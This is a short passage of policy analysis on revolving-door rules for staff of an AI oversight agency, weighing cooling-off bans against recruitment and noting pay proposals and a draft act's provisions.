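Rules on staff moving between the agency and industry are the hardest to get right. The experts disagreed about whether such moves already mattered in AI, but several expected them to increase once rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. They also said that government ethics offices know too little about AI companies to spot conflicts of interest. A long ban on joining a developer would keep officials independent, and might keep them in the job long enough to care about the agency's future.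 But it would also deter people with the best offers elsewhere, who are often the most able to test a frontier model. Wei and colleagues therefore also propose better pay and working conditions in government. The Great American AI Act draft offers technical experts up to the vice president's salary, but it gives the centre's staff no waiting period beyond the general federal ethics rules.
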